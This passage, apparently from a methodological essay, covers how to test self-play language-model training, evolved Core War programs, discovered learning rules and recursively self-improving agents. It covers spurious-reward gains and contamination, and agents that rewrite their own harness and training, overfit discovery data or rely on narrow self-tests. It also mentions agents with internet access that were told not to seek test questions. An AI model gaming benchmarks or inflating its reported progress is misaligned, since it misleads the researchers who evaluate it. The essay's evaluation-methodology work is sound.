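| Explorer-Zero | 59.7 | 85.1 | 42.9 |
| Human-annotated tasks | 62.7 | 95.7 | 49.6 |
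| Explorer-Zero, then human-annotated tasks | 69.2 | 98.6 | 63.3 |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero, which trained by self-play without any human-written tasks, scored 59.67%, and the model trained on human-written tasks scored 62.65%. Self-play therefore produced 92% of the improvement that training on human-written tasks did. On ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory, it produced about 85%. The model trained both ways did best, but part of its lead may come from longer training, since it had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks.

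The demonstrations control for the possibility that the untrained model already knew how to do these tasks and only needed to see what was wanted. If so, a few examples should have recovered most of the gain, but on AppWorld they recovered 6 of the 34 points. The solver must have learned a good deal from its practice, though it practiced and was tested in the same apps.

Explorer-Zero also suggests that majority votes can be unreliable. In one variant, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts counted as correct. On ScienceWorld, this variant succeeded 4.8% of the time, less often than the untrained model.

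### Starting with no human data at all

"Zero data" in the names of these systems means no new data. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before self-play began, and the tasks they write reflect it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the task is to find a run of consecutive numbers with a given sum, a standard programming exercise. When a pretrained model improves on a benchmark, its pretraining data is therefore always a possible explanation.

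In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility by starting both models from random weights. The generator writes programs in a language with only a few basic instructions for changing and reading out memory. Running a program produces a string of bytes, and the learner practises predicting each byte from the ones before it. Neither model trains on text, images or any other outside data.

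The generator's reward was difficult to design because, if it were based on how hard strings are to predict, a program could raise it at will by adding random bytes, from which the learner can learn nothing. Instead, the system calculates how training on a string would change the learner's weights, and gives more reward if that change is in the same direction as the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Noise changes the weights in no consistent direction, and a string that the learner has mastered hardly changes them, so both earn little.

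The test was to predict real data, including English text, photographs, speech, melodies and DNA. Prediction errors fell steadily with more self-play, following the same kind of curve as ordinary training on real data. A learner trained on random programs in the same language improved much more slowly. The generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512, but Cowsik and colleagues found no such program in 164 million random draws.

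A further experiment tested the tasks on new, small models instead of the learner that had shaped them. The researchers built training sets from the generator's output up to different points in the run and trained new models on each. Models trained on sets that included later output were better at predicting real text, sound and images. This is good evidence that the generator was learning to write more useful tasks.

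Leaked test data can't explain these results, with the small exception that the researchers used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The main limitation is scale. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest model that Zhao and colleagues trained on self-written code. They also contain no facts about the world, since their training data had none. A hand-designed source of artificial grammar did better on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

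### Improving without useful tasks

Two studies from 2025 gave researchers a reason to distrust gains on mathematics benchmarks. In one of them, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards unrelated to good reasoning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Rewards for correct formatting alone, and even for wrong answers, also produced large gains, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts.

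So about three quarters of the improvement did not require knowing which answers were right. If a random reward can produce that much improvement, so could a majority vote that is often wrong or a self-written curriculum of no value.

The effect of random rewards depends on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which people wrote after Qwen2.5 came out.

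In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen2.5's training data had included the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, which it could hardly have done without having been trained on them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, and on these only correct rewards gave stable gains.

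Contamination explains why Qwen might have answers to recall, but not how random rewards would help it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues instead explained the effect of random rewards through clipping, a part of the training method that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word.

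If the limit is 20% in either direction, a word with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can reach the lower limit of 0.72. Random rewards push the word up and down equally often, and the limit only stops downward pushes, so likely words become more likely on balance. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles code, which works well on these problems. Reinforcing that style raises its score, while a model whose usual style works less well would gain nothing.

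Other researchers have disputed both accounts. One reply covered in *Checking the Checkers* calculates that the clipping effect is too small to carry a useful signal. The reply also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) suggests that clipped training on random rewards mainly makes a model's output less varied and does not extract information from the reward. It also points out that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, since the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are so similar.

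More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the mathematics problems as well. It trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the random tokens in one condition and was left out in the other. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply between the two, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Neither condition contained a problem to solve, so the content of the problems can't explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that an instruction can prompt useful behaviour, and random updates can then reinforce some of it.

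The dispute is unsettled, partly because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping rules. Testing self-play may not require settling it, because under all of these explanations, a benchmark score can rise even when the model learns nothing from the training tasks.

### How much of the self-play gain this could explain

The main comparisons for Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Few don't include random rewards or format-only rewards, so we have to rely on indirect evidence.

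Some evidence suggests that much of the gain from self-play comes from better use of abilities the base model already had. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averages 46.7 on the benchmarks Zhao and colleagues used, and training the same base model with Absolute Zero raised its average to 46.8. Self-play may have recovered the same abilities that ordinary fine-tuning would have.

The scores reported for untrained models also vary surprisingly widely. Huang and colleagues report that untrained Qwen3-4B scores 87.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 92.1 after R-Zero. Yu and colleagues report 72.6 for the same untrained model and 90.6 after R-Zero. The gain is 4 points in one evaluation and 18 in the other, mainly because the starting scores differ. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, R-Zero's project page reports a gain of 14 points for this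 model and the conference paper reports 5, again mostly because the starting scores differ. A model without instruction training may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program fails to recognise. Its score can then rise after self-play because it has learned to write the answer in a box.

OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, may be the clearest case of a score rising more than the model's knowledge. Its MMLU-Pro score more than doubled, from 20.2 to 41.5, after it trained on questions from an untrained Challenger, and training the Challenger added nothing. A batch of its own mathematics questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about law and biology.

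Other evidence suggests that the tasks do matter. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered scores by 1.4 points in Absolute Zero, and lowered mathematics scores by 3.0 points in R-Few and 3.8 in DiagEvo. If all questions worked equally well, how the proposer chose them should make no difference. A trained proposer might only be writing questions of a difficulty that draws out existing ability more efficiently, but that would still be a benefit of the curriculum.

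Self-play in Absolute Zero raised Llama's average by only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for training on human-curated problems. Llama seems to gain less from this kind of training whatever the tasks are, so its small gain from self-play isn't further evidence that the method only works on Qwen.

The Absolute Zero models improved by three and two problems out of 30 on the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than Qwen2.5. This is weak evidence, because the standard error of a 30-problem test is about 5.5 percentage points at a success rate of 10%.

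A reasonable reading of the results for these three systems is that almost any training that rewarded well-formed answers could have produced a large part of the gain on Qwen models, and that the choice of tasks added a few points. The case for Explorer-Zero is stronger, because demonstrations recovered little of its gain and a poor version of the same method made the model worse.

### A procedure for testing self-play

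The usual requirements for a fair comparison, such as equal budgets and repeated runs, still apply. The following steps address problems specific to language models.

1. Give the untrained model a fair chance. Try several prompts, include a few worked examples, and use a scoring program that accepts any clear statement of the answer. Choose the prompt on validation questions, and include the developer's instruction-tuned version if there is one.
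2. Use at least three model families. One should be a family on which random rewards have done little, such as Llama. Train each on human-made tasks too, because a small gain from self-play means something different if human tasks produce a large one.
3. Run a random-reward control. Keep the self-written questions and the number of steps, but decide each reward by a weighted coin toss, with the same average as the real rewards.
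4. Run a format-only control. Reward every answer that ends in the required form, whether or not it is correct.
5. Run the system with an untrained proposer. This shows whether learning to write tasks adds anything.
6. Test on new questions. Use competitions and exams from after the model's data cutoff, combined until there are a few hundred questions, along with freshly generated problems. Generated arithmetic is certain to be new but covers very little of mathematics.
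7. Look for leaks. Give the model the beginning of each test question and see whether it can complete the rest. Search the self-written tasks for test questions as well, since a proposer that remembers a benchmark can put it back into the training set without anyone noticing.
8. Test outside the domain of the generated tasks. A system that writes programming puzzles should face mathematics, science and some ordinary office work. Some of these tests should need a different answer format from the one in training.
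9. Fix the number of rounds in advance or choose it on separate validation questions. Continue for a few rounds past the peak and publish the whole curve.

Suppose that a proposer writes mathematics questions, and the runs produce these invented scores:

| Run | Old benchmark | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 40 | 20 |
| Untrained, best prompt | 44 | 22 |
| Format-only reward | 47 | 23 |
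| Random reward | 52 | 22 |
| Self-play, untrained proposer | 54 | 26 |
| Full self-play | 56 | 29 |

Comparing only the first and last rows on the old benchmark gives a gain of 16 points, but random rewards account for 12 of them. On new questions, the full system is 6 points ahead of the better control, and 3 of those points come from training the proposer. The gains from format and from random rewards shouldn't be added together, because both controls may be drawing out the same ability. With only a few runs, the better control's score will also be partly due to luck, so the report should give the full system's lead over each control.

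Contamination is still possible when a model trained with random rewards doesn't improve, because correct rewards can strengthen a model's memory of the answers. New questions are therefore needed as well, but they don't stay new for long. The 2025 AIME was a clean test for Qwen2.5, but anyone repeating these experiments on a model released in late 2026 has to assume that it was trained on the problems and solutions.

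## Testing the programs and algorithms an open-ended search discovers

Some open-ended searches produce a program, algorithm or design that works by itself once the search is over. Such a discovered artifact is easier to test than a pretrained language model. Researchers can freeze it and run it on human-made opponents, datasets or problems that played no part in the search, including problems written years later.

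As with trained agents, researchers must not use the held-out tasks to choose which artifact to report. But an independent run here means an independent search. Testing one program a thousand times measures that program's score precisely, but doesn't show how often the search finds programs as good.

### Evolving programs for Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs share a ring of 8,000 memory cells and take turns executing one instruction each. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a program can overwrite its opponent's code with instructions that crash it. Common strategies include placing such instructions at intervals through memory (bombing), making many copies of the program, and scanning for the opponent before attacking.

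Each run starts with one human-written program. Every round then adds a program meant to beat all the earlier ones:

1. Write candidates. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, works from a short manual of the game's language. It writes new programs and modifies existing ones.
2. Fight. A simulator puts each candidate in memory with the earlier programs for up to 80,000 steps. At every step, the programs still alive share a fixed amount of credit, so a candidate does best by outliving the others. Its score is the average over 20 battles with random starting positions.
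3. Keep variety. The system sorts candidates into a grid by how many processes they launch and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one in each cell. Later modifications can start from any cell.
4. Add the champion. The best candidate of the round joins the list of opponents.

Beating one's predecessors is an internal measure of progress, like ANNECS, and it can mislead. Core War programs can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When Kumar and colleagues made new programs face up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one, the number of these cycles fell by 77%, but some remained. New programs could therefore keep beating earlier ones without getting any better at the game, so the researchers also tested them against programs written by people.

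### One evolved program for each human program

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate one-round search of 1,000 iterations against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied 96.3%. A program that the language model wrote in one attempt, with no evolution, beat 1.7% on average.

The 96.3% is the share of human programs that at least one evolved program beats or ties. It is not a held-out result, because for each human program, the search had evolved a program specifically to beat it. The figure shows that the search can nearly always produce a program that at least ties an opponent used during evolution. That is still impressive, given how badly the language model did without evolution.

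On average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the 294 human programs. Almost all of these opponents were held out, because each evolved program had faced only one of them during the search. Excluding that opponent would lower the average by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

A held-out version of the joint figure would count a human program only if an evolved program beats or ties it after evolving against other opponents.

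### Solved by any artifact, or by a single one

The two percentages are examples of two metrics that apply to any collection of artifacts. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if artifact i solves task j and 0 if it doesn't, with A artifacts and M tasks:

any-artifact share = (1/M) × Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢⱼ

single-artifact share = (1/(A × M)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

The first is the share of tasks that at least one artifact solves. The second is the share that an artifact solves on average. They can rank two searches in opposite orders. Suppose that two searches each produce five programs, and that a researcher tests all of them on the same ten opponents:

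| Invented search | What its programs beat | Any-artifact share | Single-artifact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Two opponents each, with no overlap | 100% | 20% |
| Generalists | The same seven opponents | 70% | 70% |

The any-artifact share never falls as the collection grows. If programs failed independently of one another, ten programs that each matched 27.9% of opponents would jointly match 1 − 0.721¹⁰, or 96.2%. Real programs tend to fail on the same hard opponents, so ten of the evolved programs would probably match fewer. The share still depends on the number of artifacts, so it means little unless the report also gives that number.

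The better metric depends on when someone has to choose an artifact. A programmer who can run every candidate on the actual problem and check the answers benefits from the whole collection. A Core War player has to enter a program before seeing the opponent, so the single-artifact share is the relevant metric. If a rule picks the artifact from a description of the task, the fair metric is the success rate of the artifacts the rule picks.

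### What more rounds added

For the full version of Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues started a run from each of 96 varied human programs. They then tested the champions one at a time against 317 human programs. They defined a champion's generality as the share of those programs it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length they tried, even when each new program had to beat only the latest champion.

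*Digital Red Queen*, a summary by Sakana AI, which ran the study with MIT, describes this as getting robust programs without having to "train on the test set". That is mostly right, because the system wrote every opponent in a run after the first program, and its programs still got better against human-written ones.

Kumar and colleagues don't say whether they removed the 96 starting programs from the 317. Any overlap could explain little of the rise, because each run starts with only one of the 96. At most one of the 317 opponents would be familiar, which would account for 0.3 percentage points, or a little more if the set contains close variants of that program.

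The evolved programs may also have inherited some of their strength from human code. In the longer runs, each round started from all the earlier champions, which, according to the description of the method, included the human starting program. The one-round baseline did not start from any human program. To measure the effect, one could compare each champion with the program its run started from, or repeat the runs from programs that the language model wrote.

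The longer runs also used more computation than a single round. A control with the same budget would spend all its iterations on the first opponent. It would probably produce an even narrower specialist, and if so, the changing opponents caused the rise. A harder comparison would evolve one program directly against half of the human programs and test it on the other half.

The study's best-known result is that one champion beat or tied 84.54% of the human programs, with 254 wins and 14 ties in 317 match-ups. This shows that the method can produce a strong program, but Kumar and colleagues picked that champion afterwards as an example of good performance. Someone who runs the method once should expect a score closer to the average for the final round, which the paper plots but does not state as a number. Choosing the champion on half of the 317 programs and scoring it on the other half would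 have avoided inflating its score.

### How strong the human opponents were

Beating 80% of human programs is more impressive if the programs are good. Kumar and colleagues collected the human programs from two public code repositories, which may hold beginners' exercises alongside expert work. Core War players usually compare programs on smaller benchmarks, which Corewar Docs' *Benchmarks* describes as collections chosen for a consistent level of difficulty across a representative range of strategies.

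An anonymous commenter in a Hacker News thread, copied on frontpage, ran the two showcased programs on one such benchmark, Wilkies, where they scored 34 and 85. The game usually awards three points for a win and one for a draw, so drawing every round would give 100. The commenter also pointed to an older program for evolving Core War programs, which had produced one that scored 93.

The commenter called this a "quick and dirty check", and corewar.info's *The Corewar Benchmarks* describes Wilkies as a bit out of date, with only 12 programs. The check is weak evidence, but it suggests that a program can beat most of a large, unsorted collection and still lose to a few good opponents. Reporting results separately for weak and strong human programs would show whether this is true.

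In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) reran the Digital Red Queen code with newer language models. They compared a single search with four linked searches that exchanged champions, keeping the total number of language model calls about equal. When each of the four searches used a different model, their combined grid had champions in 80.6% of its cells, against 63.0% for a single search. The total fitness of those champions was more than double that of the single search's champions.

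The improvement on held-out human programs was much smaller. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best score rose from 77.5% to 85.0%, and across the four models the gains ranged from 2 to 12 percentage points. These gains are also uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs of the same method was as high as 14 points. Donaghy and Rastogi don't say how many programs they held out, but all their averages fit scores that move in steps of 5 points, as they would with 20 opponents. They also report peak scores, and if these come from the best round of each run, the held-out programs were used to choose that round.

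### Discovered learning rules

A search can also discover a learning algorithm. People normally design the rule that determines how experience changes an agent's network. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), a second network learns to serve as that rule. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The system trains many agents this way and adjusts the second network so that they earn more reward.

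To test the rule, researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch on the test game. This training means the test is not zero-shot transfer for the agents, but the rule itself must not have changed in response to that game.

By this standard, the Atari result for a rule called Disco57 is not held out, because the researchers discovered the rule on the same 57 games, although they tested it with new agents. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it. Those three benchmarks are therefore better evidence that the rule is generally useful. A later rule, Disco103, was discovered on 103 environments and was stronger.

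People designed the games in both discovery sets, so these results don't show whether generated tasks can produce a good rule. An earlier rule, from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), came only from toy environments and still achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) instead used randomly generated games. Random neural networks determined how each game's state changed and which actions earned reward. A screening step kept games in which an ordinary learning algorithm could do better than simple action patterns, and 16 of these became the discovery set.

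Gaspard then froze the rule and tested it on six human-designed games, training five new agents on each. DQN is a standard hand-designed algorithm. The last column is the share of the distance from the untrained rule to DQN that the discovered rule covered:

| Game | Untrained rule | Discovered rule (GREMLIN) | Disco103 | DQN | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
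| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |

The discovered rule did better than the untrained one but worse than DQN on every game, so training it on meaningless games improved it in ways that generalized, though not enough to match DQN. On four generated games outside the discovery set, agents trained with it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, so testing only on new generated games would have made the rule look nearly as good as DQN.

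Some of these averages combine very different scores. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule. All five agents used the same rule, because Gaspard's budget allowed only one discovery run, so the spread between them doesn't indicate how good a second discovery run would be.

Disco103 did better than Gaspard's rule on five of the six games, but this isn't a fair comparison of human-made and generated tasks because Disco57 alone needed about 34 billion steps of experience, while Gaspard's rule had 225 million. Gaspard suggests a more useful control in which rules are discovered on simple procedural tasks or unscreened random games with the same amount of computation.

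### Hidden datasets for algorithm discovery

Language models can also write learning algorithms as ordinary code. Many benchmarks for this score an algorithm on a held-out part of the dataset it was developed on, which doesn't show whether it works on other datasets. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a task generator that separates development from scoring.

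Each DiscoGen task gives the model a working codebase with parts missing and discovery datasets for experiments. In one task, the model writes the loss function and the network for a reinforcement-learning agent, using a simulated walking creature and the Atari game Freeway. The test then uses a pushing task and Craftax. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the model has finished, so the model can't look at it. The generator can produce about 99 billion tasks by combining 14 research areas with different datasets and missing parts.

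Goldie and colleagues picked a fixed set of tasks by hand and tried three openly available models on it. They rated the resulting algorithms with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a larger gap between two ratings means that the higher one should win more often:

| Source of the algorithm | Discovery datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard human algorithms | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
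| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

DeepSeek's algorithms were 98 Elo points behind the human ones on the discovery datasets and 146 behind on the test datasets. Under the usual Elo formula, the human algorithms would win 64% of comparisons on the discovery datasets and 70% on the test datasets. Devstral2's algorithms also did worse relative to the human ones on the test datasets, while GPT-OSS's did slightly better. Between a third and a half of all attempts produced no valid algorithm, often because the code fitted the discovery datasets too closely, for example by assuming data of a particular size.

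These models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the gap to human algorithms is probably out of date. The case for hidden datasets doesn't depend on it. In a second experiment, another language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for DeepSeek, using results from 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks over 30 rewrites. These are the ratings of the algorithms DeepSeek then wrote:

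| Tasks used to improve the instructions | Discovery datasets | Test datasets | Test datasets in unfamiliar research areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The instructions from five tasks did slightly better than those from 30 tasks on the discovery datasets, but 89 points worse on the hidden datasets. More variety also helped in unfamiliar research areas, although the confidence intervals there overlap. Hidden datasets don't fully prevent contamination, because a language model may already know which algorithms suit well-known datasets.

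### When the problem is the target

AlphaEvolve also uses language models to evolve programs, and Kumar and colleagues list its discoveries in job scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. In each case, people posed the problem and the system searched for a program that scored well on it. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* reports that ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants.

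Such systems can produce results more valuable than anything that has come out of Core War. A faster way to multiply matrices is useful in itself, and a proof that it is correct is better than any number of test cases. A scheduling program, however, needs a held-out test, because it will have to handle jobs that didn't exist during the search. The fair test is to run it on later jobs or in a different data centre.

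Even a perfect score on scheduling would not be evidence about open-ended search, because people had already decided that scheduling was worth improving and the search never had to find a useful direction by itself. Digital Red Queen comes closer to testing that, since its programs evolved mainly against one another and still improved against human-written ones. But people chose the game and the rules for winning it, and any program that wins at Core War is good at something its human players care about.

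## Testing a system that chooses its own direction over many rounds

People set the goals for AlphaEvolve and Digital Red Queen, but the hardest systems to test choose their own. In these systems, an agent built on a language model examines its abilities, decides what to improve and makes the change. The changed version then runs the next round, which is why researchers call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI). The agent can train its model or rewrite its harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, tools and memory.

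Nobody knows in advance which abilities such an agent will change, so it's hard to decide what to test. A long run also gives the agent and its builders many chances to look at test scores, and each look makes the test a little less independent of the system.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

An agent that rewrites its instructions so that it reasons for longer before answering might get better at mathematics and worse at short factual questions. A mathematics benchmark would show only the improvement. A panel, which is a set of benchmarks that cover different abilities, would show both changes if each benchmark had a separate score. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026) describes how a revision to an agent's memory system can improve one ability while the overall score stays the same or falls.

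A panel should also include tasks at different distances from what the agent practised. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, studied three methods by which agents rewrite their own instructions, tools or code while playing a game. With six games, that makes 18 combinations of method and game. These are the numbers that improved:

| Test | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| New instances of the same game, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
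| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that relies on the same main ability | 9 of 18 |

When the agents replayed earlier instances, scores fell in 8 of the 18 combinations. Two of the games have only five test tasks each, so some of the rises and falls are probably due to chance. Still, a researcher who tested only new instances of the same game would have concluded that self-improvement nearly always works.

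### RSI-Env

In *RSI-Env* (November 2026), Qu, Fan and colleagues let Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, improve itself for ten rounds of up to three hours each. Its first harness was deliberately minimal, little more than a loop that sent the model the task, ran one command and showed it the result. The agent could rewrite this harness, make training data, train the model and run its own tests. Its notes and failed experiments carried over from round to round.

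When the agent submitted a new version, a separate program checked only that the version was valid and ran. If it passed, it replaced the previous version.

The experiment had three settings:

- No direction. The agent had to improve its capabilities in general, avoid regressions, and decide for itself what to work on.
- A broad ability. Separate runs asked for better reasoning, better use of knowledge, or better completion of tasks with tools.
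- A named benchmark. The agent could request its score on that benchmark during the run.

In the first two settings, the agent didn't know which benchmarks the researchers would use and never received a score from them. The final panel had four: GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems), SimpleQA (500 short factual questions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks, each counted as passed if one of three attempts succeeds). These are the scores, in per cent:

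| Direction given | GPQA | AIME | SimpleQA | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2 | 53.3 | 82.0 | 12.4 |
| None | 73.2 | 56.7 | 77.2 | 9.0 |
| Reasoning | 69.2 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 53.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 5.6 |
| Use of tools | 70.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 14.6 |

With no direction given, two of the four scores rose, including GPQA, and two fell, including SimpleQA. The average rose by 0.8 points. Anyone who tested only GPQA or only SimpleQA would judge the run a success or a failure depending on which they used. The knowledge run had the largest trade-off, with a gain of 6 points on SimpleQA and a loss of 12 on GPQA.

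Access to scores didn't reliably help. The agent reached 60.0% on AIME and 18.0% on Terminal-Bench when those were its targets, but when it targeted SimpleQA, its score there fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

### How much of the change is noise

The undirected run's gain of 3.3 points on AIME is smaller than the standard error of a single score. Each version tried all 30 problems three times, so the gain amounts to three more correct attempts out of 90. If all 90 attempts were independent, a score near 55% would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 90), or 5.2 points. If the three attempts at a problem always had the same result, there would be only 30 independent results, and the standard error would be 9.1 points.

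The higher figure is probably closer. An average over 90 attempts can be any multiple of 1/90, but all 13 AIME scores in the main results are multiples of 1/30. The chance of this happening by luck is less than one in a million. The GPQA scores also all match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, and the SimpleQA scores a whole number out of 500. The published scores therefore seem to use one result per question, despite the three attempts, which would make the AIME gain one extra problem.

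The GPQA gain is more substantial, at 16 extra questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the gain of 8 points is a little under two standard errors. The SimpleQA loss of 24 questions is also a little under two standard errors, so the evidence that the agent got worse at factual questions is about as strong as the evidence that it got better at science. The Terminal-Bench loss is three tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance.

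These calculations leave out the variation between runs. Qu and colleagues report one result for each condition, with no repeats or error bars, so we don't know what a second undirected run would do. Their results suggest that it could be quite different. The largest AIME gain, 16.7 points, came from the run meant to improve tool use, while the run on reasoning gained nothing. Every change in the table is also relative to the same starting scores. If the starting system scored low on AIME by chance, every AIME change looks better than it is. Scoring the starting system several times would be an easy way to check this.

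The undirected run is also weak evidence about many rounds, because it had only one accepted change in 29 hours, to the harness. The knowledge run had two. The first rewrote the harness and raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version of the agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. The original agent might have done the second step equally well, and testing that would require a run in which the original agent makes every change.

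Qu and colleagues also tried two stronger, fixed improvers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on the same Qwen system. Given no direction, Astra raised the system's GPQA score by 5.6 points and its AIME score by 6.7, while Sol's version did worse than the starting system on all four benchmarks. Sol stopped after 1.3 hours and Astra after 7, so the comparison does not separate the improver's ability from how long it worked.

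### Vague goals and hidden questions

RSI-Env withheld the scores, but its test questions came from well-known public benchmarks. Its agents were told not to look for the questions, but they had internet access. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used 520 hidden questions written by experts.

In Aspire, published in August, an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, such as becoming a better physicist. It has to work out what the goal means, find or write training data, and decide how to check its own progress. It can train a model or edit a harness. The test questions cover six such goals. If they are spread evenly, each goal has about 87 questions, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. With that many questions, the test can detect a large change in an ability but not a small one.

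The agents routinely completed the mechanical work of training models and editing harnesses, but gains from training were rare, and further training could erase them. Agents often chose training data that didn't fit the goal, then relied on narrow tests of their own that failed to predict the hidden results. Their best harness did worse than the human-built Qwen-Agent.

RSI-Env lacks that last comparison. A system that starts with a bare loop has a lot of room for ordinary improvements, and its gains may only bring it closer to a harness anyone could download. Adding a good human-built harness to the baselines would show whether the agent had done more than that.

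People can also judge the finished systems directly. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents received the same base model and an instruction to train the strongest model they could, with no benchmark named. The models were then judged on held-out data and in blind comparisons by people. Human comparisons suit an undirected system because people can make requests that no test designer thought of. But the agents then refined their models using feedback from human users, so judging the second versions fairly would require new people and new requests.

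### One suite for feedback and another for the final score

A test can be protected even if the agent sees some scores. *ParetoRSI-Gym*, released in October 2026, gives the agent one test suite to learn from and reserves another for the final score. The agent has five rounds to improve a small language model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding, using training data it finds on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets.

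After each round, the agent gets a score in every subject and can read the questions the model answered wrongly, though not the correct answers. It can continue from the newest model or go back to an earlier one. Researchers score the model on the second suite only after the last round. A filter rejects training data that shares 13 consecutive words with a question in either suite.

Claude Code with Opus-5 was the best of the three agents in the main experiment. Averaged over three starting models and all five subjects, its final-round models scored about 1.0 point higher than the starting models on the sealed suite, while its versions with the best feedback scores scored 2.3 points higher. Choosing a version by its feedback score therefore more than doubled the gain without using the sealed suite. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and starting model, the version with the best feedback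 score came before the last round, so keeping the newest version would usually have been a mistake.

The sealed suite is similar to the feedback suite. Both come from the same benchmark in four of the five subjects, the exception being coding. A sealed suite of this kind can show that a model has learned particular questions, but a model may still score higher on it by learning the format. The largest gain in the study was in medicine, where a model's score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%, partly because the model learned to finish with an option letter, which it had often failed to do. An open-ended system therefore needs a sealed suite that is also different in kind from the feedback suite.

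### How a held-out suite wears out

Suppose a system produces 20 equally good versions, and a researcher scores each on a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring version will look about 3.7 points better than it is. With 5 versions the inflation is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. It is smaller if the versions tend to get the same questions right by luck, or if one version really is much better than the rest.

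This is the winner's curse, familiar from auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the value most. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the term to self-improving language models. For a single choice, it is easy to correct by testing the chosen version again on new questions and reporting only the second score.

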